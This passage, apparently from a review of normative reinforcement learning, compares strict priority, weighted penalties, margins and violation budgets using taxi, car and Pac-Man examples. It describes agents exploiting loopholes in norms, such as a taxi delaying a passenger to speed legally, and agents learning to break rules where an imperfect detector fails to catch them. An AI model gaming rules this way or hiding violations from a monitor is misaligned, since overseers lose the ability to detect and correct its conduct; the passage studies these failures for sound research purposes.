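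A simple remedy is to train $Q_V$ on the number of violations. Fighting would then have a value of −2, and a two-step unloading a value of $-1-\gamma$, which is always better. Alcaraz's judge already does this by adding up the violations of all norms at each step. Neufeld is wary of graded penalties because they bring back the problem of choosing magnitudes, whose effects on behaviour are hard to predict. That worry is smaller under a strict priority, where only the relative sizes of the penalties matter, but counting every violation as one still means choosing those relative sizes.

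### When one duty matters more than another

An agent that counts violations can choose badly when every option violates a norm. Hatschka and colleagues discuss Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to take a child to hospital in an emergency. Each option breaks one duty, so the counts are tied, and a reinforcement learning agent in the parent's position would let the task reward decide. Neufeld acknowledges this difficulty. The theorem prover can rank two norms that contradict each other directly, but these two duties conflict only because of the circumstances. Neufeld proposes weighting the violations in future work.

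Hatschka and colleagues' solution combines ranks and weights. They write norms in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit all the rules. They express each duty as a *weak constraint*, which the solver may break for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down, and so on. In the dilemma, the duty to the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2, so no number of broken promises could outweigh the emergency.

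Weights are useful when several less important duties can together matter as much as a more important one. Suppose one duty is more important than each of three others but no more important than all three together. The designer puts all four at the same level, with a weight of $k$ for each of the three and $3k$ for the fourth. A designer could use the same scheme for a learning agent by keeping one violation signal per level. Alcaraz suggests something similar, with a separate signal for each norm and a preference order over the signals. If several minor violations should be able to outweigh a serious one, the alternative is a different penalty for each norm.

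Designers who use violation budgets can also resolve conflicts in order of importance. Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure that starts with the limit on the most important objective and checks whether any policy can meet it. It then adds the next limit, and continues until no policy can meet them all. With $K$ objectives, this requires solving at most about $K$ constrained problems, and a binary search would require fewer. In the dilemma, the procedure would accept a budget of zero for neglecting the child and stop when it added the limit on breaking the promise. A designer would still have to decide what to do about norms ranked below that one, since the parent may be able to keep some of them.

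All of these methods put norms before the task. Neufeld notes that the task may sometimes be important enough to pursue despite violations, and that the 2024 method cannot allow this.

### The car that stays in the garage

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues used this limitation to argue against strict priority. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. The probability of a collision is zero if the car stays in the garage and above zero if it leaves, however carefully it drives. Under strict priority, the car therefore stays in the garage, whatever its passenger wants.

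Neufeld's strict agent in the larger Pac-Man maze and the safest agent in Skalse and colleagues' grid had already behaved like this. Better training would not necessarily fix it, because staying put can be the correct solution to the problem the designer posed.

The same argument applies between norms. If avoiding collisions ranks above a duty to take injured people to hospital, the car can't take them either, since any trip carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues point out that in risky environments, an agent under a strict order may ignore all its lower-ranked norms as well as its task. The car would stay in the garage even if there were some risk there, as long as it was slightly lower than the risk on the road.

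A finite penalty avoids the problem if it is not too large. If the trip is worth 60 and the probability of a collision is one in a million, the car leaves the garage at any penalty weight below 60 million. Above that weight, the car stays in the garage, as it would under strict priority. The previous section treated the weight needed to imitate strict priority as a target, but here a designer would want to stay below it.

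### A ranking that can bend

Neufeld and colleagues wanted to keep a ranking of norms but let a large improvement in a lower norm outweigh a tiny loss in a higher one. They score each policy by

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{G}{r_{\max}}\right] + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m_i - v_i}{m_i}\right].$$

$G$ is the task reward for a run, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. $v_i$ is the number of times the agent breaks norm $i$, and $m_i$ is the maximum, so the last fraction is 1 for perfect compliance and 0 for the worst case. More important norms have a higher rank $w(i)$, and two norms may share a rank. The base $b$ is at least 1.

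This is the sum of powers from Sherali and Soyster's theorem, which guarantees a strict order when $b$ is large enough. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately choose a small $b$, using 10 in their experiments. A program trains agents with many penalty weights and keeps the weights whose agents score highest.

For the car, suppose that a collision ends the trip, that avoiding collisions is the only norm and has rank 1, and that a successful trip earns 0.8 of the maximum reward. Staying in the garage scores $b$. A trip with a small collision probability $p$ scores about $b(1-p) + 0.8$. The car leaves if

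$$p < \frac{0.8}{b}.$$

With $b = 10$, the car would take up to an 8% risk of collision per trip, which no passenger would accept. Limiting the risk to one in a million would require $b = 800,000$. A base of 10 may suit Pac-Man, but it is dangerously low for a car, which is hard to tell from the phrase "ten times as important per rank".

The score is really a weighted penalty in another form. Multiplying it by $r_{\max}$ and leaving out the constants gives task reward minus a penalty of

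$$\frac{r_{\max}\, b^{\,w(i)}}{m_i}$$

for each violation of norm $i$. If agents learned perfectly and nothing were discounted, the designer could calculate these penalties directly and skip the search. The search is useful because trained agents fall short of the optimum, and the penalties that produce the best agents in practice may be quite different.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of $b$ in a version of Pac-Man with two ranked norms. The higher norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100. The lower one prohibited eating ghosts, except blue ones. For each value of $b$, they took the best penalty weights their search had found and plotted how often the agents broke each norm. As $b$ rose, the agents met the deadline only slightly more often but broke the lower norm much more often. Their game scores rose because eating the other ghost also earns points.

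Pac-Man can satisfy both norms by eating the blue ghost in time. But the ghosts move at random, and passing up the orange one slightly increases the risk of missing the deadline. Under a near-strict order, that slight increase decides the choice, as it does for the car. The experiment supports the garage argument in a setting where the designer probably wouldn't have expected a conflict.

Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties using only $b = 10$, then rescored the same agents for the other values of $b$. The best penalties for a very high base may therefore not have been among those they tried, which could explain some of the loss on the lower norm.

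### A margin around the best action

A designer can also loosen the strict priority order instead of changing the score. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that a strict order is too rigid when accepting a minimal risk would bring a large saving. Their model therefore allows *slack*, an amount by which the agent may fall short of the best value on a higher-priority objective. They tested it on semi-autonomous driving.

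Unlike the thresholds described earlier, slack is measured from the best achievable result. Tercan and Prabhu compare a threshold to asking to arrive within 30 minutes, and slack to asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. A threshold can be impossible to meet, but some action is always within the slack because the best one is. Wray and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the desired policy if the slack is small enough, but according to Tercan and Prabhu, slack that small usually leaves no room for the compromises designers want.

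Alcaraz applies the idea to norms under the name *δ-lexicographic selection*. The agent keeps every action whose violation value is within a margin $\delta$ of the best and picks the most rewarding of these. Skalse and colleagues' tolerance $\tau$ works the same way, but they wanted it only to absorb errors in the Q-values. Alcaraz also uses the margin to give up a little compliance for more reward. The example has three actions:

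| Action | $Q_V$ | $Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority selects a. With a margin of 0.3, both a and c pass the first test, and c is selected because it earns more. A penalty weight $w$ between 6.25 and 25 also selects c. Actions a, b and c score $10$, $20 - w$ and $15 - 0.2w$, so c beats b if $w > 6.25$ and beats a if $w < 25$.

The two rules give different answers if c earns only 11. c then beats a only if the weight is below 5 and beats b only if the weight is above 11.25, so no weight selects c. The margin still selects c, because 11 is more than 10 and the violation value has not changed. A budget of 0.2 expected violations gives a third answer, in which the agent takes b with probability 0.2 and a otherwise, earning $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 10 = 12$.

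| Rule | c earns 15 | c earns 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | a | a |
| Weighted penalty | b, c or a as the weight rises | b or a as the weight rises |
| Margin of 0.3 | c | c |
| Budget of 0.2 | c | b one time in five, otherwise a |

On average, the budget does better than the margin in the second case, earning 12 instead of 11 for the same expected number of violations. But it does so by choosing b at random one time in five. A designer who objects to this would need a margin, or a budget that rules out randomising, to get c.

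### How much a margin permits

A margin solves the garage problem. With $\delta = 0.001$, the car may make a trip with a collision risk of one in a million but not one with a risk of 1%. But the margin applies separately to each decision. If every trip has a risk of 0.0005, the margin permits them all, and over 10,000 trips the car can expect five collisions. Within a single run, by Skalse and colleagues' bound, a margin of 0.3 could allow as many as thirty discounted violations at $\gamma = 0.99$. A violation budget limits the total over the run, though it also resets on each trip if the designer treats each trip as a new run.

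Like the tolerance, a fixed margin also depends on the unit of the signal. Alcaraz suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the range between the best and the worst action in the state:

$$\delta(s) = \frac{\rho}{100}\Big(\max_a Q_V(s,a) - \min_a Q_V(s,a)\Big).$$

In the example, the range is 1, so $\rho = 10$ gives a margin of 0.1 and the agent takes a. Changing the unit no longer matters, because the range changes with it.

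But under this version, an option the agent would never take can make a violation acceptable. Suppose the agent gets a fourth option, d, which would cause ten violations. The range grows to 10 and the margin to 1, so b now passes the first test, and the agent takes it for the reward of 20 even though it is certain to cause a violation. Similarly, a car that could swerve into a crowd at any moment would have a very wide margin for all its other actions. A fixed margin doesn't have this flaw.

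### Strict and tolerant taxis

Alcaraz compared selection by strict priority with selection using a margin in a simulated city, a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and walls. Alcaraz trained one taxi with each method for two million steps. A taxi receives a reward of 100 for delivering a passenger to a building and a penalty of 1 for each step, or 0.5 if it drives fast. One passenger waits on the road and the other near a parking spot, where the pick-up carries an extra penalty of 5. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, and the argumentation judge determines when exceptions apply.

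In the first three of four environments, Alcaraz reports no difference in behaviour between them:

| Environment | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | basic version | no violations, reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | no cost for time without a passenger, and a bonus for a pick-up | no violations, the best possible reward of 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | a simulated operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | the taxi complies with the changed norm |
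| Taxi-D | a shortcut leads over one square of pavement | the strict taxi stays on the road, the tolerant taxi takes the shortcut |

The two missing points in Taxi-A have nothing to do with the norms. The taxi's inputs don't show exactly when morning ends, so it wastes a move before picking up its passenger. (In Taxi-B the taxi waits for a norm to lapse, a behaviour that the next section takes up.)

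The rules gave different results only in Taxi-D. There, the tolerant taxi, which had a margin of 1, earned more than the strict taxi but committed one violation. This confirms that the margin works as intended, but it is little help with the garage problem, because knowingly committing a whole violation is very different from accepting a small risk of one. The experiment also doesn't test whether the taxi would have stopped at one violation, since the map had only one useful shortcut. By the reasoning above, a second shortcut would also have been within the margin.

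The tolerant taxi drove on the pavement, breaking the one norm to which nobody had proposed an exception. The stakeholders in these environments had arguments for exceptions only to the speed limit and the ban on stopping. The margin applies to the sum of violations, regardless of why each norm exists, so it overrides the judge's careful distinctions as easily as it overrides a trivial rule.

### The defence of strict priority

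The most direct objection to margins is that they bring back a number that somebody has to choose, and avoiding such numbers was one of the main reasons for preferring a strict order. Alcaraz criticises the thresholds in Neufeld's method as somewhat arbitrary, but the designer has to set $\delta$ by expert judgement too. The base $b$ is no easier to choose, as the 8% collision risk shows. Whoever picks the number also decides how much lawbreaking is acceptable, and a taxi company that earns more with a larger margin has an incentive to pick a large one.

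Under strict priority, the car can leave the garage without a margin if the designer makes the top norm require careful conduct instead of a perfect outcome. The car can fully comply with a norm to keep a safe distance and stop at red lights, even though no driver can guarantee that there will never be a collision. Much of traffic law takes this form. Strict priority then means that the car never follows more closely to arrive sooner, as most people would want. The designer can also write down when a norm gives way, as with the taxi's right to stop for passengers.

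This answer replaces one number with another, since somebody still has to decide how many metres are safe. But people can read a rule about distance, argue about it and check whether a car obeys it. A margin of 0.3 expected violations is much harder to discuss, because it applies to all norms at once and accumulates from step to step. However, norms of conduct only work for dangers that somebody has anticipated. A car that minimises collisions directly would also slow down for a hazard that no rule mentions, so a designer might want to keep a penalty for collisions lower in the order, where it can be weighed against the trip.

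Some people would accept a car that never leaves the garage. Keeping it parked follows from the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, under which any chance of a catastrophe is worse than none. Most people don't hold that preference, at least about driving, since they let their children ride in cars for ordinary outings. For them, a strict priority on avoiding collisions misstates what they want, and the design has to include some exchange rate between risk and convenience.

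Algorithms for strict priority orderings usually need a tolerance too, but it can be temporary. Skalse and colleagues let it shrink towards zero during training in their policy gradient algorithms. A tolerance meant to allow violations that increase reward can't shrink this way, because it would eventually stop allowing them.

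## When the signal is wrong or the agent avoids the norm

A designer can get the car out of the garage by changing how the agent weighs violations against reward, but that doesn't help when the violation signal itself is wrong. A weighted penalty, a strict priority and a violation budget all use the same signal, so if it returns 0 where it should return −1, all three rules permit the act.

### The taxi that waits for evening

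In Taxi-B, one of Alcaraz's simulated environments, the norms forbid speeding, but a taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed. The taxi loses 1 point of reward for each step with a passenger, or half a point at high speed, and loses nothing while empty. The trained taxi delayed picking up its passenger until evening, when it could speed without violating the norms.

The agent's reward of 140.5 corresponds to nine fast steps with a passenger. Nine steps at normal speed would have left it with 136, so it kept its passenger waiting until evening to gain 4.5 points.

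This is an example of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent follows the letter of a norm but uses a loophole to escape its purpose. None of the three decision rules prevents it. The taxi commits no violation whether or not it waits, so $Q_V$ is 0 for both plans. Increasing the penalty weight therefore has no effect. Strict priority treats the plans as tied and picks the more rewarding one, and even a violation budget of zero permits both. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) proposed several remedies, which the thesis develops.

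Any exception that brings extra reward can have this effect. In a version of Pac-Man that Alcaraz discusses, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except to protect himself from an orange ghost next to him. Eating ghosts earns points, so he has a reason to seek out orange ones. Logicians discussed similar problems in the 1990s. Alcaraz cites Prakken and Sergot's example of the holiday cottage and its white fence. An owner who wants a fence might paint it white and think that is enough to comply.

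### Defining avoidance

Alcaraz's definition relies on the difference between complying with a norm and not violating it. A step avoids a norm if an exception defeats the norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and neither of these defences applies:

1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while complying with the norm.
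2. The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have caused it.

(The thesis literally requires only that one defence be missing. But then a car that drives on the pavement because the road is blocked would be avoiding the norm, and Alcaraz considers that car's behaviour correct.)

An ordinary violation signal can't detect avoidance, so Alcaraz splits it in two. The compliance signal $C$ is −1 when the agent does what the norm forbids, and the defeat signal $D$ is −1 while an exception defeats the norm. Together they give the violation signal:

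$$V = \min(0,\; C - D).$$

| Situation | $C$ | $D$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm in force, agent complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Norm in force, agent does not comply | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exception applies, agent complies anyway | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Exception applies, agent uses it | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent must also learn whether it caused the exception. It learns a Q-function for the defeat of each norm, with a modified update:

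$$Q_D(s,a) \leftarrow Q_D(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\min\big(D,\; \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\big) - Q_D(s,a)\Big].$$

The agent takes the minimum of the signal instead of the usual sum because an exception can last for many steps. With a sum, a longer drive during the same exception would look like a larger defeat.

An agent is *responsible* for a norm's defeat if it could have chosen an action with a higher $Q_D$. The taxi could have fetched its passenger in the morning and delivered them before evening, with a $Q_D$ of 0. Waiting has a $Q_D$ of −1, so the taxi is responsible. It would not be responsible if a traffic jam had held it up until evening whatever it did. The agent remembers its responsibility, and a new signal, $C_\dagger$, returns −1 when the agent is responsible for a norm's defeat and doesn't comply with that norm. Alcaraz trains the agent on this signal after it has learned $Q_C$ and $Q_D$.

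This test is very strict and is based on causes, not intentions. If one street carries a slightly higher risk of a traffic jam than another, a taxi that takes the riskier street becomes responsible for any lateness that follows, even if it chose that street for an unrelated reason. A small error in $Q_D$ can also make the taxi count as responsible.

### Three remedies and six test cases

Alcaraz's remedies are all strict priority orderings, in which $\succ$ means "takes priority over":

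| Method | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Lex | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R$ |
| Lex-C | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R$ |
| Lex-O | $Q_V \succ Q_{C\ddagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R$ |

Lex first minimises violations, then minimises avoidance, and then maximises reward. Lex-C adds $Q_G$, the number of goals the agent expects to reach, and $Q_C$, the agent's compliance with norms whether or not an exception applies. A Lex-C agent therefore prefers a fully compliant route to a goal even when somebody else caused the exception. Unlike Lex, Lex-C requires the designer to specify which states count as goals.

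Lex-O lets an agent use an exception it has caused if it had a good reason to cause it. To allow this, its signal $C_\ddagger$ is the same as $C_\dagger$, except that it stays at 0 once the agent has taken a step that was the best way to reach some goal, kept violations to a minimum and didn't rely on an exception the agent had caused.

Alcaraz tested the methods on six small problems and compared them with an agent that maximises reward alone:

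| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only road | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. A household may buy from the national grid only if it takes less shared energy than is optimal | take the optimal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
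| 4. The same household takes less in order to share with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. A tram may speed only when late, and waiting brings more passengers | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The tram is at a very busy stop, where serving more people is a separate goal | wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

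When a method ranked two routes equally, Alcaraz recorded the worse one. The reward-only agent is a weak baseline because it breaks the norm outright in cases 3, 4 and 6. An agent that minimised violations would do better in those cases, but in case 5 it would still have the tram wait and then speed, because that breaks no norm.

Lex-O's perfect score depends on a moral judgement about case 4. Alcaraz thinks a household that shares its energy is then allowed to use the exception, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. If the household is not allowed to use it, Lex-C would get all six cases right and Lex-O only five. All the cases are deterministic, and the methods consider only exceptions that the agent causes. Two taxis could each create the exception that the other needs, which Alcaraz leaves for future work.

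Alcaraz builds strict priorities, but $C_\dagger$ is just another signal and could be used with the other rules. For example, a city could set a small penalty for avoidance and a large one for violations, or give each taxi a separate budget for avoidance.

### When using an exception is good planning

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, more people adopted dogs, partly because dog owners could go outside for walks. Alcaraz sees nothing wrong with adopting a dog for this reason if the person wanted one anyway. People can also hide their motives, and a law against such adoptions would hurt genuine dog lovers. Alcaraz holds artificial agents to a higher standard because they have no rights and should behave ideally, not just permissibly.

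This standard can make legitimate exceptions useless. Suppose the permitted right turn at a red light counts as non-compliance, and waiting for green reaches the same goal. Lex-C and Lex-O would then always wait, because both rank compliance above saving time. But lawmakers presumably allowed the turn so that drivers would use it.

The same conduct can also count as compliance or avoidance depending on how the designer writes the norm. Suppose parking is banned on a street from 8:00 to 18:00, and a driver waits until 18:00 to park. If the hours are part of the norm's condition, the norm no longer applies and the driver complies fully. If the designer writes a general ban with an exception for evenings, the driver has caused the exception by waiting and would be avoiding the norm.

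Alcaraz concedes that distinguishing a norm's conditions from its exceptions takes more expert knowledge than these methods use. The designer could record the purpose of each exception, which the agent cannot learn from $C$ and $D$. For example, the evening exception exists to help taxis that are running late, so a taxi that makes itself late to use it defeats that purpose. Waiting for a parking ban to end, by contrast, doesn't defeat the purpose of the ban.

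### Missed violations and false alarms

A detector can also report the wrong facts. Suppose the taxi's labelling function recognises only 70% of illegal stops and wrongly reports speeding on 2% of trips at 50 kph. The numbers from the original taxi example then become:

| Action | $Q_R$ | Actual violations | Average detected | Score at $w = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | 0.7 | 65 |
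| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 | 0.02 | 59 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

With a perfect detector, a penalty weight of 50 was enough to prevent illegal stops. Now the taxi stops on the road. If the detector misses a violation with probability $m$ and raises a false alarm for the lawful alternative with probability $f$, the effective penalty is only

$$w\,(1 - m - f).$$

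A weight of 50 gives $50 \times 0.68 = 34$, which is less than the 40 points the taxi gains by stopping. The weight would have to exceed 58.8. If $m + f$ reached 1, no weight would be enough.

Strict priority doesn't allow the stop, but it makes the taxi drive at 30 kph because any false alarm rules out 50 kph. Driving at 50 kph carries no risk of a violation, unlike the small but real risk that the car avoided by staying in the garage. A tolerance of 0.05 would solve the problem, since 0.02 is within it.

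Under a budget of 0.5 detected violations, the taxi does best by stopping 71% of the time and otherwise driving at 50 kph. The detector counts 0.5 violations on average, but the taxi actually commits 0.71. To hold actual violations to 0.5, the designer would have to lower the budget to 0.36. An auditor using the same detector would not notice anything wrong.

False alarms also accumulate on long trips. Suppose each lawful step triggers one with probability 0.02 and the detector catches 70% of real violations. A shortcut that breaks one norm but saves 35 steps then has fewer expected alarms than the lawful route, so an agent that gives strict priority to avoiding alarms would take it, even for no extra reward. This is the reverse of the prolonged-episode problem, because each additional step now adds a small expected penalty.

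These corrections assume that errors are random, but real labelling errors often follow a pattern. A camera might miss 30% of illegal stops because it misses nearly all of those under bridges. A learning agent that tries many places to stop will discover that only stops under bridges go unpunished. After training, almost all its illegal stops may be ones that the camera misses, however well the camera did on its test data. Increasing the penalty weight would only strengthen the incentive to stop under bridges. More generally, penalising the behaviour that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide that behaviour.

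### Detectors that learn what counts as a violation

For norms that are hard to write down, researchers have trained classifiers on examples. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the strip, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text.

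The classifier did worse on the short descriptions of actions in the text games. On average, it rated "annoy teammates" and "shoot robbers" as closer to normal, but "go north" as closer to deviant. The wording also mattered, as each action had three descriptions written by different people. In a superhero game, two sets of descriptions led the agent to behave well most of the time. The third set, in which the classifier confused some good and bad actions, led to a mixture of good and bad behaviour.

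Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, measured how much harm such errors cause. They took 25 text adventure games and labelled every morally significant event in the source code. This gave them a perfect detector to compare with a learned one, which was 63.4% accurate on a hard test of moral judgement. Each detector lowered the Q-values of actions it classed as immoral by 10, which practically banned them:

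| Detector | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The immorality score adds up the severity of each immoral act. Nearly all the harm that remained with the learned detector came from its errors. The decision rule also mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act, the score was 2.15 with the learned detector and 1.26 with the perfect one. They tried only that penalty, and a larger one might have worked better. The agents also completed less than 4% of the games, so the results provide little evidence about situations later in the games.

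Today's language models are much more capable than the one behind that detector. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer classifier for each type of violation in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games. On average, the classifiers were 88.8% accurate and caught 89.6% of violations.

A detector with good average rates can still raise many false alarms when violations are rare. The data contain nearly 100 examples of killing and almost 20,000 choices that don't involve killing. At the average rates, a detector would catch about 90 of the killings but raise more than 2,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real. As the taxi example shows, an agent with a strict priority and no tolerance would avoid every harmless action that ever set off an alarm.

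Mujtaba and colleagues avoid retraining the agent by mixing the classifier's preferences with the agent's own at the moment of choice. They compared this with an agent that received a penalty for predicted harm during training. In ten games, with violations scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100, they found:

| Agent | Points earned | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 29.7% | 162 |
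| Penalty during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Reward and classifier weighted equally | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier only | 11.9% | 95 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1% | 82 |

The agents in the last three rows targeted one type of violation at a time, and the figures are averages. The penalty during training removed most of the excess violations and reduced the score by two points. Mixing in the classifier after training removed slightly more violations but lost nearly half the points. Like a compliance filter, this method changes individual choices without letting the agent learn a better plan. Mujtaba and colleagues also showed that reversing the classifier's preferences makes an agent commit more violations, even if it has already learned to avoid them.

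A detector can also learn from how other agents react. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) placed agents in games where they could punish each other with a "zap". Each agent saw every zap and trained a classifier to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The agent then received a small bonus for punishing in line with that prediction and a penalty for punishing against it. The classifier soon predicted punishments well, and groups of agents with the classifier cooperated better than groups without it.

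An agent can predict punishments accurately without recognising wrongdoing. In one game, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Some groups nevertheless settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred, and punished agents who planted other colours. Agents also zapped each other to compete for food, so some of the training examples had nothing to do with norms.

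Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after a fixed number of steps because, when it kept learning, the group's rewards rose at first and then fell. They suggest that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifier received no new examples of it and could no longer classify it as forbidden. The same could happen to any detector that continues to train on the behaviour it suppresses.

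### Four kinds of disobedience

Even a correctly detected violation may need different responses depending on why the agent committed it. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of intentional violation:

| Kind | Example | Reason given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | none that justifies it | sanction, and check the monitoring |
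| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | a justification | waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists post banned images to promote breast cancer self-examination | an explanation of why the rule should change | sanction, and record the protest |
| Trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off wealth | none | sanction, and ignore as a call for reform |

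Direct violators hope that nobody notices or think the sanction is worth it. A taxi that breaks a norm because the reward exceeds the weighted penalty belongs in this group. Protesters and trolls want people to see what they do. Unintentional violations are a separate category, and Slavkovik and colleagues suggest a milder response to them and clearer information about the rules.

Slavkovik and colleagues' system first determines which norms apply and whether the agent broke any. It then checks any justification against the evidence, classifies the violation and selects a response. An agent whose claims fail the check counts as a direct violator by default, so it can't escape a sanction just by claiming to protest. They have not tested the system, and they assume that the institution running it makes no mistakes.

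A speedometer reads the same in three of the four examples, so a violation signal based on speed alone can't distinguish them. If the signal is used for training, the designer has to decide which cases to penalize. A justified exception should not be penalized, but Slavkovik and colleagues still record it as a breach with a waived sanction. Alcaraz's compliance and defeat signals preserve the same information, which a single violation signal would lose. A regulator could use such records to notice a taxi that claims to be late every evening.

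However, checking each incident separately would not expose the taxi that waits until evening. It really is late when it speeds, so the evidence supports its justification. To detect the avoidance, the regulator would also need a record showing that the taxi could have fetched its passenger that morning but didn't.

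## Do the methods work beyond small games?

Most of the experiments so far used grids small enough for an agent to store a Q-value for every state and action. There are far too many possible camera images or sentences to do that, so larger systems use neural networks to approximate Q-values. The proofs assume exact values, so only experiments can show whether the rules still work with approximate ones.

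### Six sets of norms in a larger maze

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined penalties for violations with two standard deep learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action and learns from a large store of past moves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. The Pac-Man maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, so Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts per game, at 200 points each. Automata monitored the norms, and the networks received the automata's states along with 83 facts about the game.

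| Norm set | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Vegan | eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | eat no ghosts, except that blue ones are permitted |
| Hungry | eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry and Vegan together, with Hungry more important |
| HungryVegetarian | Hungry and Vegetarian together |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | HungryVegan, plus a duty to stop for one turn after eating a ghost |

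HungryVegan contains a direct conflict, since Pac-Man must eat a ghost and must not eat one. The last set adds a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Finding weights by trial

This maze was far too large for the exact method of calculating penalty weights, so Neufeld and colleagues used a program to search for them. For each norm set, the program tried 100 combinations of penalties, with a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm. It trained five agents with each combination, had each agent play 1,000 games, and used the base-$b$ score of the results to choose which penalties to try next.

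Before the search, Neufeld and colleagues used hand-picked penalties to find out how long the agents had to train, testing up to 20 million steps. Vegan needed 2.5 million steps, while HungryVegan needed 20 million. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search with 500 such agents takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. As a check, they ran a search on the merchant game. The search found different penalties from the exact method, but the merchant learned the same behaviour with either set.

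### One norm is easy, two in conflict are not

For the final test, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents per setting and had each play 10,000 games. Each cell gives the result for DQN first and PPO second:

| Norm set | Deadlines missed per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 / 0.73 | 3.71 / 3.64 (all ghosts) | 84% / 85% |
| Vegan | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% |
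| Vegetarian | – | 0.053 / 0.024 | 90% / 88% |
| Hungry | 0.12 / 0.06 | – | 82% / 83% |
| HungryVegan | 0.41 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 1.03 | 18% / 82% |
| HungryVegetarian | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 89% / 86% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.86 / 1.10 | 77% / 90% |

With DQN, the Vegan agents' average score fell by 621 points, from 1,490 to 869. The ghosts had been worth roughly 740 points, so the Vegan agents played the rest of the game better than the agents without norms.

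PPO's low figure for Vegetarian is less impressive because its agents also ate few blue ghosts, which the norms permitted. They averaged 0.73 per game, while agents without norms averaged 1.82. Neufeld and colleagues think the inputs they chose made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. DQN broke the norm slightly more often but made full use of the exception for blue ghosts.

In HungryVegan, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost by the deadline, and PPO came close to this. DQN won only 18% of its games. It missed the deadline in 41% of them and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In about half its games it did neither, which means its score never reached 100 and it broke no norm. The agents may have learned to avoid scoring, or the ghosts may have caught them early.

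This result doesn't prove that DQN can't handle conflicts. The search used PPO to find the weights for HungryVegan, and DQN then trained with the same weights. DQN won 77% of its games with HungryPenaltyVegan, which contains the same conflict, again using weights found for PPO. But DQN also did worse than PPO on both sets with the hand-picked penalties, so the weights are probably only part of the explanation.

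The search can also miss better weights. For HungryVegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues tried a different pair from the one the search had selected. With the new pair, DQN missed 0.08 deadlines per game instead of 0.17 and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts instead of 0.21, a clearly better result by the study's own score.

All these agents used weighted penalties. The study shows that penalties can work with neural networks, but it included no agents with a strict priority or a violation budget.

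### Why delayed penalties failed with images

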